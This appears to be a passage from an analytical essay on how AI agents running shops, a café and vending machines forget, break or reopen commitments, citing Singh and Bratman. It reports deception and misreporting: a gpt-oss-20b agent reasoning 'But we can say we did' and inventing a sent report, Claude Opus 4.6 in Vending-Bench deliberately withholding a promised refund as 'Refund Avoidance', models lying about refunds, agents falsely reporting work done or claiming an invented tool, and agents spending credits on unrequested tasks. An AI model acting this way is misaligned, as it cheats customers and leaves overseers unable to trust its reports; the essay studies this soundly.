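Each model was run only three times. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time, and a model that recommends it 40% of the time would do so in none of them about a fifth of the time. The contrast between GPT-5.6 Terra and the four unanimous models probably reflects a real difference, but the order of the models in between could easily be luck.

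The replay also may not test forgetting. By the time Luna recommended dismissal, its context contained the handbook, the employee's history and the leading question. A replay from that point is close to a test that supplies the record, and it can't show whether any of the seven models would have looked up the handbook unprompted in the preceding months. TechFeed says the lab replayed the same scenario but doesn't say at which message the runs began. Runs that began before the instruction to search would be better evidence about forgetting.

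The differences between models show that the same material can lead to different decisions, but they don't make GPT-4o's reluctance a lapse. A model could follow the policy and still keep the employee, because the handbook said that repeated lateness "could" lead to reduced hours or termination, and Luna itself offered a final written warning as an alternative.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation for the results of a second set of replays, which covered the search for a replacement. One applicant's record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes. All 21 runs recommended hiring the applicant, and models treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what the dismissed employee had done, 18 of the 21 runs concluded that the store should check references before hiring. Luna then failed to reach any of the applicant's referees,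 but still gave the applicant a paid trial shift. After that, Luna again recommended hiring, and 17 of the 21 replays did too. If the two counts come from the same set of runs, at least 14 runs called for a reference check and then recommended hiring without one.

The decision to check references was probably still in the context window when the models set it aside. The trial shift may have gone well, and the models may have treated it as a substitute for references. If a model explained this, the change would be a revision rather than a lapse, but TechFeed does not report the reasons the models gave. Andon Labs eventually required at least one confirmed reference, and the store did not hire the applicant because no referee had confirmed anything.

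### The 91-minute lateness in July

News Anyway reports another late opening in July. An employee told Luna to expect a half-hour delay, and Luna answered "no stress, get here safe". The employee sent no further update and opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged the event as "no issue".

One late arrival does not earn a warning under the handbook, but an agent applying the rule would have recorded this one as unexcused, at least for the 61 minutes the employee had not announced, so that it could count towards the three that do. If Luna had already found its handbook by then, finding it did not change how Luna handled the next late arrival.

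Only News Anyway places the incident after the dismissal, but other coverage indirectly supports that order. Mint and TechFeed both highlight that the dismissed employee once opened the store 68 minutes late. If the same person had also opened it 91 minutes late before the dismissal, both accounts would probably have used the larger number.

The models Luna ran on also suggest that the 91-minute lateness came after the dismissal. Andon Labs wrote on 14 August that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 "at the time" of the dismissal, which implies that it had since switched to another model. News Anyway reports that Luna was running Claude Fable 5 when it logged the lateness. If Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8, the July lateness came after the dismissal, and so also after the handbook search, which preceded the dismissal. This isn't proof, since the lab could have alternated between models, but a dismissal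 earlier in July and a lateness late in the month would fit all the dates.

Luna seems to be a role with its own notes and tools, and Andon Labs changes the model that fills it. The friendly replies may have come from more than one model, and the model that wrote the handbook may not be the one that stopped applying it. A new model would not have learned the rule in training, so it would depend entirely on what Luna's notes and scaffolding put in its context.

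If the July lateness did come last, the handbook may have dropped out of Luna's context again after the dismissal was settled. Fable 5 may instead have had the rule in its context and let the employee off. The employee may also have had a good record, and a manager might reasonably be patient with such a person, though "no issue" is an odd description of a store that opened an hour and a half late. Staff seem to have expected patience anyway. One who had worked there since the opening told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". With such a lenient default, Luna would be unlikely to issue a warning unless the handbook was in its context, and a late employee's message in July gave it no more reason to search for the handbook than earlier messages had.

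## What becomes of promises made to customers and collaborators?

Luna's attendance rule applied to the staff in general, and nobody was waiting for Luna to enforce it. A promise is made to a particular person, who may plan around it and can remind the agent, while a handbook provides no such reminder. The field accounts only partly support the expectation that agents will therefore keep promises better than policies, and some of the worst episodes involve no broken promise.

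### Who owes what to whom

In the 1990s Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who studies how software agents deal with one another, developed an account of what he called social commitments. In a social commitment, a debtor owes a creditor a result once a condition holds. Researchers write this as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The furniture shop's promise to refund a deposit if a lamp hasn't arrived by 24 March becomes C(agent, customer, no lamp by 24 March, deposit refunded).

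Singh also described what the two parties can do with a commitment:

| Step | Who takes it | In the case of the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Debtor | The agent promises the refund on 3 March |
| Discharge | Debtor | The agent pays the refund |
| Cancellation | Debtor | The agent tells the customer that it won't pay after all |
| Release | Creditor | The customer tells the agent to forget about the refund |
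| Delegation | Debtor | The agent hands the refund to the shop's bookkeeper |
| Assignment | Creditor | The customer asks the agent to pay her sister instead |

If the lamp arrives on 20 March, the condition can no longer come true and the commitment expires. If 24 March passes with no lamp and no refund, and neither party has ended the commitment, the agent has violated it.

Singh called these commitments social because they depend on what has passed between the parties, not on what the debtor has in mind. An agent whose summary omits the refund therefore still owes it. In his terms, openly revising a promise means cancelling it, often while making a new one in its place. Singh's commitments always have a creditor, so his account doesn't cover an agent's private decision to stop stocking a snack.

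His scheme also separates a promise from a report. "I will send the document" creates a commitment, while "I have sent the document" only reports an action and is true or false when the agent writes it. A false report can do more harm than a missed deadline because the creditor believes the agent has kept its promise and stops asking about it. The agent then loses the reminder that might have led it to do the work.

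### What the Stockholm café owed

The Stockholm café that the AI agent Mona runs for Andon Labs opened in mid-April 2026. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), people brew and serve the coffee while Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires the staff and manages the stock.

Mona made at least two sales that committed the café to deliver something later, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A customer paid $952 for 300 codes to give away, each good for one coffee, or about $3.17 a cup. A startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. The café took in about $4,659 in its first two weeks. If that includes both payments, more than a quarter of its income was for things it had yet to deliver.

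Mona needs to remember very little to keep the coffee promise. Whoever receives a code gets the right to a coffee, and Mona delegates the work to a barista. The holder presents the code at the counter, where it serves as both a reminder and a record of the promise. The pastry promise is harder to keep because the new name has to stay on the menu every day for three months, and nobody presents a code to remind Mona. If Mona rewrote the menu in the second month from a note that contained the old name, perhaps only the startup would notice. PYMNTS published its article on 15 May, a month after the opening, too early to know whether the café would keep that promise for the full three months.

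The café could also fail its customers by closing, even if Mona forgot nothing. According to AP, less than $5,000 of its budget remained in May, and it was unclear how long the experiment would last. If it closed, customers who still held codes would lose their coffee.

Mona's best-known failures are missed deadlines. It missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and then placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service, according to PYMNTS. The number of deadlines it met isn't public, so its miss rate is unknown. Sprudge, a coffee news site that draws on AP's reporting, adds that Mona sometimes misses the bakery's deadline, and staff then take sandwiches off the menu for the day.

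Mona didn't promise to meet any of these deadlines. They were the wholesaler's cutoffs for orders, and a café that doesn't order owes the wholesaler nothing. If Mona broke a commitment, it was to an employee. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one emergency delivery at 5 a.m. Mona manages the baristas, so it had probably promised him the day off. He may have agreed to come in, which would release Mona from that promise, but PYMNTS doesn't say whether Mona asked or told him.

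The café also shows how much a written list can help. When Andon Labs sent the lease, Mona immediately drew up a prioritised task list that included the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. The café opened, so somebody presumably paid in time. Unlike the deposit, ordering deadlines recur, and no message announces them. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that staff blamed the ordering problems on limits in Mona's memory. That is plausible for missed deadlines, but it explains less well why Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, which looks like poor judgement. The baristas see only what Mona orders and writes to them, so their diagnosis is a guess.

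When Mona orders the wrong thing, it often sends the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order, according to an Andon Labs passage quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). An order commits the café to take and pay for the goods, so Mona is cancelling that commitment or asking to be released from it. It does so openly and for a reason, which makes these revisions rather than lapses. The emails still take up the suppliers' time, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argues that experiments like this should keep a human involved in any action that affects outsiders.

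Willison compares the emails to an incident in AI Village, an experiment by the organisation Sage in which several agents work on shared goals. The agents sent the programmer Rob Pike unsolicited thank-you messages, which infuriated him. The messages offered nothing and asked for nothing, so they created no commitment, and a count of broken promises would miss this kind of harm.

### What the vending agents promised

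Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users, six language models and over $14,000 in sales. It includes excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning, which the accounts of the café mostly lack.

In the costliest episode, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1, including special orders. It sold one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price and offered another $50 of credit for $1. A third asked for a thousand of these credits. The agent agreed to give him $50,000 in credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After he had used another $13 on his other orders, the agent gave him a balance of $48,987.

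Someone then asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent wrote to Andon Labs that it had taken about $40 for goods that would cost about $493,345, and asked whether it should revise the pending orders to avoid insolvency. It eventually cancelled the orders.

The agent had not forgotten these promises, since it had just added up what they would cost. Avoiding bankruptcy is also a good reason to revise them, and a better one than any the agent had for making them. Whether the cancellations were fair to the customers depends on what the agent told them and whether it returned their dollars, and the report covers neither. Better memory would not have helped the agent deliver a Cybertruck for $1. The outcome suggests that agents can break promises because they made them too easily.

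In the excerpts, agents made some promises to other agents. In one office, two agents handled daily operations under a third that acted as chief executive. After a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent told the chief executive that it would have a proposal ready within two hours. The chief executive immediately praised the two-hour timeline as "systematic excellence", before any work had been done. Andon Labs' excerpt does not show whether the proposal arrived.

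A GPT-5 agent made a promise that fits Singh's formula. It told Andon Labs that it would post an order number and delivery estimate (the result) as soon as a cardholder had ordered an Apple Watch (the condition). In the same message, it promised to stop filling Amazon shopping carts for human approval. It was almost certain to keep that promise because it had no tool for filling carts. It had made up the tool earlier in the conversation and kept claiming to have it when challenged.

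Sometimes an agent knows about an obligation but cannot meet it. Andon Labs' staff handle refunds by hand, and they were once slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. The chief executive agent, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4, tracked this as task 442, noted that it had been blocked for more than 30 minutes, and called the delay a "nuclear" crisis. The obligation was in its context throughout, and if anything the agent recorded too much. It created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style, which would make it harder to find a real promise among them later.

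Andon Labs gives no figure for how many promises its agents made or kept, and it would have difficulty producing one with its monitoring system. The oversight models that read the agents' messages see less context at once than the agents do, so they would seldom see both a promise made on Monday and the lack of follow-up by Friday. Andon Labs also acknowledges that in many cases these models can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth. The lab periodically reviews longer stretches of history, which could catch some broken promises, but it uses these reviews to look for misbehaviour in general.

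### Reports of work that nobody did

Andon Labs' agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders. The lab thinks most of these statements were unintentional. The correct information may have left the agent's context window, or the agent may not have used a tool to check. When challenged, the agent usually apologises and corrects itself. The correction is better evidence of an unintentional error than the apology, because an agent that is eager to please might apologise even if it had been right, but it can give the true status of an order only if it has found it.

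In another case, the agent knew that it was making a false report. Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. He suggested that it paste the text or email it to him. In its reasoning, the agent considered several replies, including a promise to send the file, which it could not have kept. It noted that it couldn't send email, then added, "But we can say we did." It then wrote that it had sent the document to his address, and made up a link and a summary in which the inspection had found no fire hazards. Memory played no part, because the agent had noted that it couldn't send email only a few lines before its reply.

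False reports were also the main trouble at HurumoAI, a startup that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed entirely with AI agents. Tangermann's *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos* describes the company's task, which was to build Sloth Surf, a web app that would waste time on the internet for its users. The agents produced plans for development, user testing and marketing, but Ratliff said, "It was all made up." He told Ash Roy, the agent serving as chief technology officer, that he wanted to hear only about things that were real.

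An agent may have promised to run user tests, forgotten to, and made up results when Ratliff asked for news. Or it may never have promised anything, and simply produced a plausible progress report when asked for one. A task list would have helped in the first case, but in the second it might only have given the agent more items to mark as finished. Tangermann's article quotes none of the agents' notes, so we can't tell from it which happened. The team did have a working prototype after three months, but it is unclear how much of that was Ratliff's doing.

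The same agents could also pursue a task that nobody had given them. When Ratliff joked that the company should hold an offsite gathering, the agents began to plan one while he was away from the chat, using up $30 of credits. They kept going without a reminder because every message from one agent prompted another to reply. In a busy channel, agents attend to the tasks under discussion, which may not be the ones somebody is waiting for.

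*I Handed an AI Agent 27 Domains and a Deadline* (codenamev, 2026) is a longer account of a single agent. The blogger set up Minerva, an agent running on Claude, and told it to build a business. The post gives the total as 72 days, although its dates, 30 January to 22 March 2026, are only 51 days apart. Minerva wrote and launched a service that tells users whether software is working. It also reported some features as complete when they were broken in production, and occasionally forgot work it had done in earlier sessions.

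An agent that reports a broken feature as complete treats its promise as kept when it isn't. If an agent instead forgets finished work, it may believe it still owes something it has already delivered, and do it again. Repeating the work wastes money, but the false report is worse for the person waiting, who has been told that nothing more is needed.

The blogger thinks Minerva falsely reported features as finished because it had deployed the code and assumed, without checking, that it worked. This differs from the invented inspection report, because Minerva had done most of the work and may have believed its own report. The blogger then made a rule that no feature counted as finished until Minerva had signed up as a new user and gone through every step. When Minerva did this on another of the blogger's projects, it found a registration process that failed without any error message.

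Minerva also took on follow-ups, the kind of promise most easily forgotten. By the end of the period, the blogger could tell it to look after every new customer, and it would set up their page, send a personal welcome email and write again 48 hours later. The blogger presents this as a success, but the service had only ten users at the time, and the blogger doesn't say how many of the second emails went out on time. Minerva also had scheduled jobs to prompt it and a task tracker that recorded which tasks depended on others, so the follow-ups may not have relied on the model's memory at all.

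### A refund promised and withheld

In the cases so far, agents promised too much, lost track or lacked the means to deliver. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, broke a promise in a different way during the simulated year of Vending-Bench. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' post of 5 February, describes a simulated customer named Bonnie who complained about an expired Snickers bar. The agent politely promised her $3.50 and never sent it.

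Claude World quotes the agent's reasoning as including "Every dollar counts" and "Let me just not send it". The agent also reckoned that answering more emails would take more than $3.50 worth of time, a strange reason not to pay, since a refund would probably have ended the correspondence. Inc., the business magazine, likewise describes the agent as offering the refund and deciding against it after thinking it over. The agent therefore seems to have made the decision after the promise, while considering that same payment. It remembered the commitment and did not keep it, so a better memory would not have changed the outcome.

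At the end of the simulated year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and, by its own estimate, had saved hundreds of dollars this way. If the typical refund was $3.50, saving even $200 would mean nearly 60 unpaid refunds. Some of these may not have been broken promises, because the agent may have refused many customers outright or ignored them. The summary gives both the promise and the decision to break it only in Bonnie's case. The gain was also small, since $500 would have been about 6% of the model's average final balance of $8,017.

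The agent referred to "in-game time" and "the simulation", so it probably knew that Bonnie was not a real customer. Andon Labs said this was why it was not particularly concerned, though it did see a wider question about training models to achieve goals instead of to be helpful assistants. The episode is good evidence that a model can remember a promise and break it to save money, but much weaker evidence that the same model would do this to a real customer. In the lab's 2025 report on real machines, older models made the opposite mistake and gave customers far too much.

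Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, among the models that lied about paying refunds. The lab found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, released in May, even though at its highest reasoning setting that model went through more than twice as many compactions as Opus 4.7. More compaction should lead to more forgotten promises, but not to more lies about them. However, Andon Labs was looking for deception, so it might have missed a refund that Opus 4.8 promised in good faith and then lost in a summary.

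Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences more than it objected to the act. If it handled refunds with the same motive, it might keep its promises only while it expected someone to check.

The problem returned in a later model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports, citing Andon Labs, that Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models compete. That would cover about two or three refunds like Bonnie's. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its competitors, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Truces are promises to rivals, but these came out of schemes to coordinate prices, so customers may have been better off when Opus 5 broke them. The counts also don't show how many truces each model agreed to, and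 a model that breaks 11 of 40 is more reliable than one that breaks its only truce. Similarly, the $8.54 could reflect broken promises, flat refusals or a shortage of complaints.

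## Why do agents reopen settled decisions and contradict earlier statements?

Unlike withholding a promised refund, which is nearly always wrong, reopening a decision may be the right thing for an agent to do. A shop that chose a supplier in April should reconsider if the supplier doubles its prices in May. In most harmful cases, the agent had no such reason, and often it didn't know it was reopening anything.

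### What a settled decision is for

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding things in advance. Thinking takes time, so it helps to do some of it before acting, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. In his example, his plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening lets his spouse arrange to meet him. His plan to see a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine to the airport, so he need only compare the cab with the bus. He loses these benefits if he keeps reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, so Bratman treats leaving an intention alone as the default.

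New information can override the default, and someone who learns that a plan has become impossible has to drop it. In a harder case from Bratman, a person who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might favour the concert, but it takes time and upsets other plans that depend on the theatre. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to see the play anyway, if the gain from switching wouldn't make up for that time and disruption. Similarly, if a review of a shop's opening hours has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $300, the review is worth $30 on average, and the shop should skip it if the time and disruption would cost more than $30.

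Settled decisions save a language model little time, because it can rethink a shop's opening hours in seconds. They matter much more for coordination, because employees, suppliers and customers plan their weeks around them and can't change those plans as quickly.

How often an agent should reconsider also depends on how fast its world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with simple planning programs that moved around a simulated grid, scoring by filling holes that appeared and then vanished. They varied how quickly the holes came and went, how long an agent took to make a plan, and how far it carried out a plan before reconsidering. Bold agents finished a whole plan first, while cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time rethinking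 plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, the bold agents kept heading for holes that had gone, and the cautious ones did better.

A shop needs to reconsider some plans rarely and others often, because its lease won't change for three years but demand for a novelty item can collapse in a week. Bratman thinks people cope through habits, since nobody can deliberate each time about whether to deliberate, and he judges a habit by its long-run results. He is wary of applying that standard to every case, because it could justify keeping to a plan the person can see is worse. But he conjectures that it may suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources. On that view, a designer could give an agent a general reluctance to reopen decisions and accept that it will sometimes keep a bad one.

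These arguments assume that the agent still has its decision and must choose whether to reconsider it. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's account needs a further norm, mainly for plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. AI agents often do something similar. When an agent has lost a decision, the question looks new to it, so it doesn't weigh and reject the earlier decision.

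### A note that leaves out the reasons

In April 2026 Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, gives this as an example of the poor memory that Andon Labs' founders had noticed. Luna evidently knew that the store had the covers but had lost track of what they were for. An agent that finds 1,000 of an item in a shop's inventory has good reason to list it for sale. However, a bookkeeping error on delivery could have led to the same listing.

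Software projects are prone to this kind of loss because code shows what its authors chose but seldom what they rejected. Suppose a coding agent adds a cache, a store of ready-made results, to a booking site on Monday, then removes it because customers are seeing outdated prices. On Thursday, a new session is asked to make the site faster, finds no cache in the code and adds one. A note that read "removed the cache" would do little to prevent this, because the agent couldn't tell whether the removal was a considered decision or a temporary measure. If the note also mentioned the outdated prices, the agent could check whether that problem still existed.

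Without the reason for a decision, an agent can also stick to it for too long. If the site later stopped changing its prices during the day, caching them would be harmless, but an agent that had only the rule "no cache" could not tell that the rule was no longer needed.

### Deciding afresh

When a decision has dropped out of the context window and is not restored, the agent decides again. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question.

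Several experiments from 2026 measure how much this matters by running a model repeatedly from the same starting point. None lasts for weeks, but the runs have no memory of one another, so the rate at which they agree estimates *c*, the chance that an agent acts consistently without the record. This estimate is probably too high, since a shopkeeping agent that meets a question again three weeks later will also have different text in its context window.

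*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) ran agents several times on each case and counted the cases in which every run reached the same decision, and those in which every run used the same tools in the same order.

| Model and type of case | Same decision in every run | Same order of tools in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, compliance | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS, compliance | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet, compliance | 82% | 44% |
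| Claude Sonnet, data operations | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus, data operations | 64% | 20% |

The compliance figures come from 50 cases per model, and the Opus figures from 25. Any two runs would agree more often than these percentages suggest, because one differing run is enough to make a case count as inconsistent. In three of GPT-OSS's cases, the decision changed between runs even though the order of tools stayed the same. A supervisor who checked only that the agent followed its usual procedure would have missed those changes.

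Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a different kind of variation. Six models each attempted 19 tasks, including scheduling and data retrieval, ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for the details they entered into those tools. An agent that has forgotten its last restocking decision would therefore probably place another order, and might well order something different.

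That resembles what happened with Luna's candles. The *New York Times* reported on 21 April that Luna could not stop ordering them, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) followed two days later. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle. Reordering out of habit would have produced more of the same candle, so the variety is some evidence that Luna was deciding anew each time without taking account of what it had already bought. But a single large, varied order would have the same result, and the press accounts don't give the dates of the orders.

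Luna may also have been carrying out a decision when it kept ordering candles. Its post *On Running a Real Business* describes the store as a place where people can buy a candle, so it had decided to sell them, but it may never have decided how many were enough. Barmann (2026), in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles*, suspects that the odd stock comes from confusion about what a store is, which better memory would not fix.

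Models also vary when they only have to give an opinion. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations moral questions about healthcare, ten times under each condition, with answers on five-point and seven-point scales. Depending on the question, the median model gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time. At 84%, two separate sessions would give the same answer a little over 70% of the time, and ten sessions in a row would all give the most common answer only about 17% of the time. At 63%, two sessions would match at most about half the time.

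A move from 4 to 5 on such a scale might not change what an agent does, so these figures make models look less steady than they would be on a yes-or-no decision. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports more consistent behaviour. In three tasks, models estimated risk from a series of observations and then chose from a graded set of responses. Faced with the same conditions again, most of them formed similar estimates and made the same choice or a neighbouring one. An agent like that would drift only a little if it lost track of its earlier decision, but a neighbouring choice could still mean a different price or opening time.

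An agent is most likely to reverse itself on hard questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 8,000 runs on 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent, averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent, averaged 4.2. Models were more often right on questions where their runs were similar. This is partly because hard questions cause both errors and variation, but even among easy questions, accuracy was higher on those a model handled consistently, by 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.8 for GPT-5. Claude, which was right on more than 90% of easy questions, showed no such difference.

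When a model wavers on a choice, the options will often be about equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bratman thought people could decide between options they had no grounds for ranking, such as two equally good suppliers. Such a decision matters only because others can rely on it. A model that has lost the decision will pick the other supplier about half the time, and each pick will look sensible on its own.

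### When somebody raises the matter again

An agent may treat a question as open because somebody asks it again, even when its earlier decision is still in its context. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent resumed giving discounts in an office where customers kept requesting them. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a paper on healthcare management, cites findings that models trained on human feedback tend to adapt their answers to the views their users express, and that a model may contradict itself when asked first which candidates are correct and then which are incorrect.

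Even the order of the options can change an agent's decision. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare pairs of research ideas, then presented each pair again in reverse order. On novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its judgement in at least 89% of comparisons and Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. On significance and clarity, Opus kept it in only 72 to 76%. Random variation between runs probably accounts for some of the changes. Both models were recent when the paper appeared, so the weakness isn't limited to older systems. A customer who reopens a question will rarely list the options in the order the agent first considered them.

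An agent may reverse a decision even when its own earlier output is back in its context. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a form of instability in language models. In Korean-language decision scenarios, requiring models to separate facts, rules of thumb and emotions before choosing an action partly reduced one form of instability across repeated trials. The paper measured the stability of the decisions, not their quality.

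Bratman's account of intention, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, helps explain why agents reopen settled decisions. Bratman argues that an intention should not count as one more reason to be weighed with the others, because a few new considerations could then outweigh a settled plan. An agent makes this mistake when it weighs "we decided to end discounts" against a customer's disappointment, the prospect of a sale and the wish to be helpful. In Bratman's scheme, the decision should have removed the discount from the options before the agent weighed anything.

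The same openness can serve an agent well. According to the Ukrainian summary, Luna at first scheduled too few employees for the busy weekend hours, then changed the schedule after discussing it with the team. This was a good revision, because the employees knew things about the crowds that Luna didn't and took part in the change. The Star also reports that Luna had muddled the schedule so badly that the store closed for three days. People plan their week around a schedule, so an agent that changes it very readily creates problems for them even when each change is reasonable.

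### What Luna told reporters and what it did

Luna has contradicted itself in public in ways that memory loss very probably can't explain. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, a phone interview from a few weeks after the opening, Luna first calls itself the store's owner, then later says that Andon Labs fully owns the store. When the reporter then asks whom unionised employees would bargain with, Luna says they would bargain with it as "the owner and operator". Sherwood News edited the conversation for length, but these statements come from one call, so the earlier answers were very probably still in the context window. Luna's answers changed to suit each question. It claimed ownership when asked about its title and the staff, but said Andon Labs owned the store when asked whether it was paid.

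Luna had also written about this in a public post, *On Running a Real Business*, which by its own account dates from 13 days after the opening. In it, Luna asked whether it owned the outcomes and answered "yes — I do." In the interview, Luna told the reporter that Andon Labs had built it and that "they own the outcome". The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the post is about who deserves the blame and the interview answer is about who gets the money. Luna still accepted responsibility in the interview for the store's success or failure.

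Its statements about tea are harder to reconcile. In April, Luna told an NBC News reporter by phone that the store sold tea, then retracted this by email. Some weeks later it told Sherwood News, again by phone, that the store stocked tea and that tea was outselling its tungsten cubes. The store may have started selling tea in the meantime, but if it hadn't, Luna repeated a claim it had already corrected.

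Luna made both claims by phone and the correction in writing, possibly because different models handled speech and text. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, citing NBC News, reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for voice, a faster and cheaper model that is more easily confused. The two models may therefore have contradicted each other, and a correction that the text model sent to NBC would not have reached the voice model unless somebody passed it on. Without a stock list, a voice model would probably guess that a boutique full of candles and books also sells tea, and it would guess the same on the next call. Luna also told Sherwood News by phone that it was Claude, but the model speaking was Gemini unless Andon Labs had changed the set-up since April.

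This division of work is normal in Andon Labs' businesses. Fortune reports that each has a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. One agent can therefore commit another to something without the other knowing. Luna admitted to Sherwood News that Wren, its voice agent, had promised customers return calls, although Luna could not make outgoing calls. When the reporter said he was still waiting for his, Luna apologised and blamed itself for not briefing Wren properly. Better recall would not have helped, because Luna had no way to make the calls.

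Agents that work together for a long time may also lose the differences between their roles. The paper on healthcare management cites simulated political debates in which agents drifted from their assigned personas towards the model's default views. In a business, a purchasing agent that had decided to hold down costs might similarly adopt the attitude of the agents around it. This is only an analogy, because the debates concerned opinions and assigned roles rather than business decisions.

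Luna's statements about money are more consistent. According to the Ukrainian summary, Luna estimated that the store needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Observer later reported Luna's estimate of monthly operating costs as roughly $14,300, or about $477 a day. Luna could have worked out both figures from the same accounts without remembering the first when it gave the second. In its post, Luna claimed that revenue was growing. That is compatible with The Star's report that the store had lost $13,000 by then, but the post did not mention the loss.

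The post also promised that if an employee performed badly, Luna would work with them first. Luna was patient with the employee it eventually recommended dismissing, but working with someone means raising the problem, which Luna apparently did not do until Andon Labs stepped in. News Anyway quotes Petersson as saying that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna's patience was consistent with the promise, but it is weak evidence that the promise guided Luna, because Luna was lenient with nearly everyone.

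### Holding on to a wrong answer

An agent can also fail by not reopening a decision when it should. Luna told Sherwood News that it kept reordering bottled water without asking whether the store needed it, relying on the thought "That's what we've always done." After Leah Stamm of Andon Labs told it to think the matter through, Luna cancelled the recurring order and offered free tap water. Like one of Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, it had carried on with its plan without checking whether it still made sense.

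The water order kept running because a recurring order needs no further decision from the agent, so nothing prompts the agent to look at it again. Nothing prompts the agent to revisit a rule about lateness or discounts either, but such a rule has no effect unless the agent looks it up, so it gets lost.

Putting the old decision back in the context window can make this fault worse if the agent treats the decision itself as a reason to stick to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this bootstrapping, in which an ill-judged decision creates a reason that tips the balance in its favour. For example, an agent might reason that the store should stock water because it has decided to stock water. Bratman tries to avoid this by denying that intentions add further reasons. Critics reply that this may leave people with good grounds for keeping up an irrational pattern of reasoning because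 it usually gives good results.

A high consistency score doesn't mean a model's decisions are correct. Qwen reached the same decision in every run on all 50 compliance cases, so any wrong decision would have been repeated every time. A person who asked such a model again in a new session would get the same answer and might take it for confirmation.

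## Do agents fail to find the commitment when it applies?

When an agent decides a question again with no sign of having settled it before, it appears to have a poor memory. The strongest version of this explanation is that the model would keep nearly every commitment it could see, and lapses only because the commitment isn't in its context window when it applies. The case of Luna's handbook fits, since Luna proposed action over the lateness only after Andon Labs told it to search. An experiment in *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) fits too. FLAN-T5, an old and fairly small model, got 36% of questions right with a limited memory and 75% right when given the one fact it needed. In about four out of five of its failures with limited memory, that fact had never reached the model.

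A commitment can go missing in four ways:

- The agent never writes it down. It promises a customer a refund and makes no note or calendar entry.
- Compaction drops it. The summary keeps the customer's order and leaves out the promise.
- The agent searches its notes, but the search doesn't return the right one.
- The agent never searches, because nothing in front of it suggests that a promise exists.

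### Promises without a record

An agent can tell a customer on Monday that it will check her order on Friday, then finish its turn without scheduling the check. Many agents run only when a message or a scheduled job starts them, so nothing happens on Friday. *Empty Commitments* (2026) calls a promise unanchored if the agent could have kept it but never made the tool call needed to do so, such as creating the scheduled job. Promises that wait for the user's next message ("once you send the file, I'll review it") are a separate category, because that message will start the agent again.

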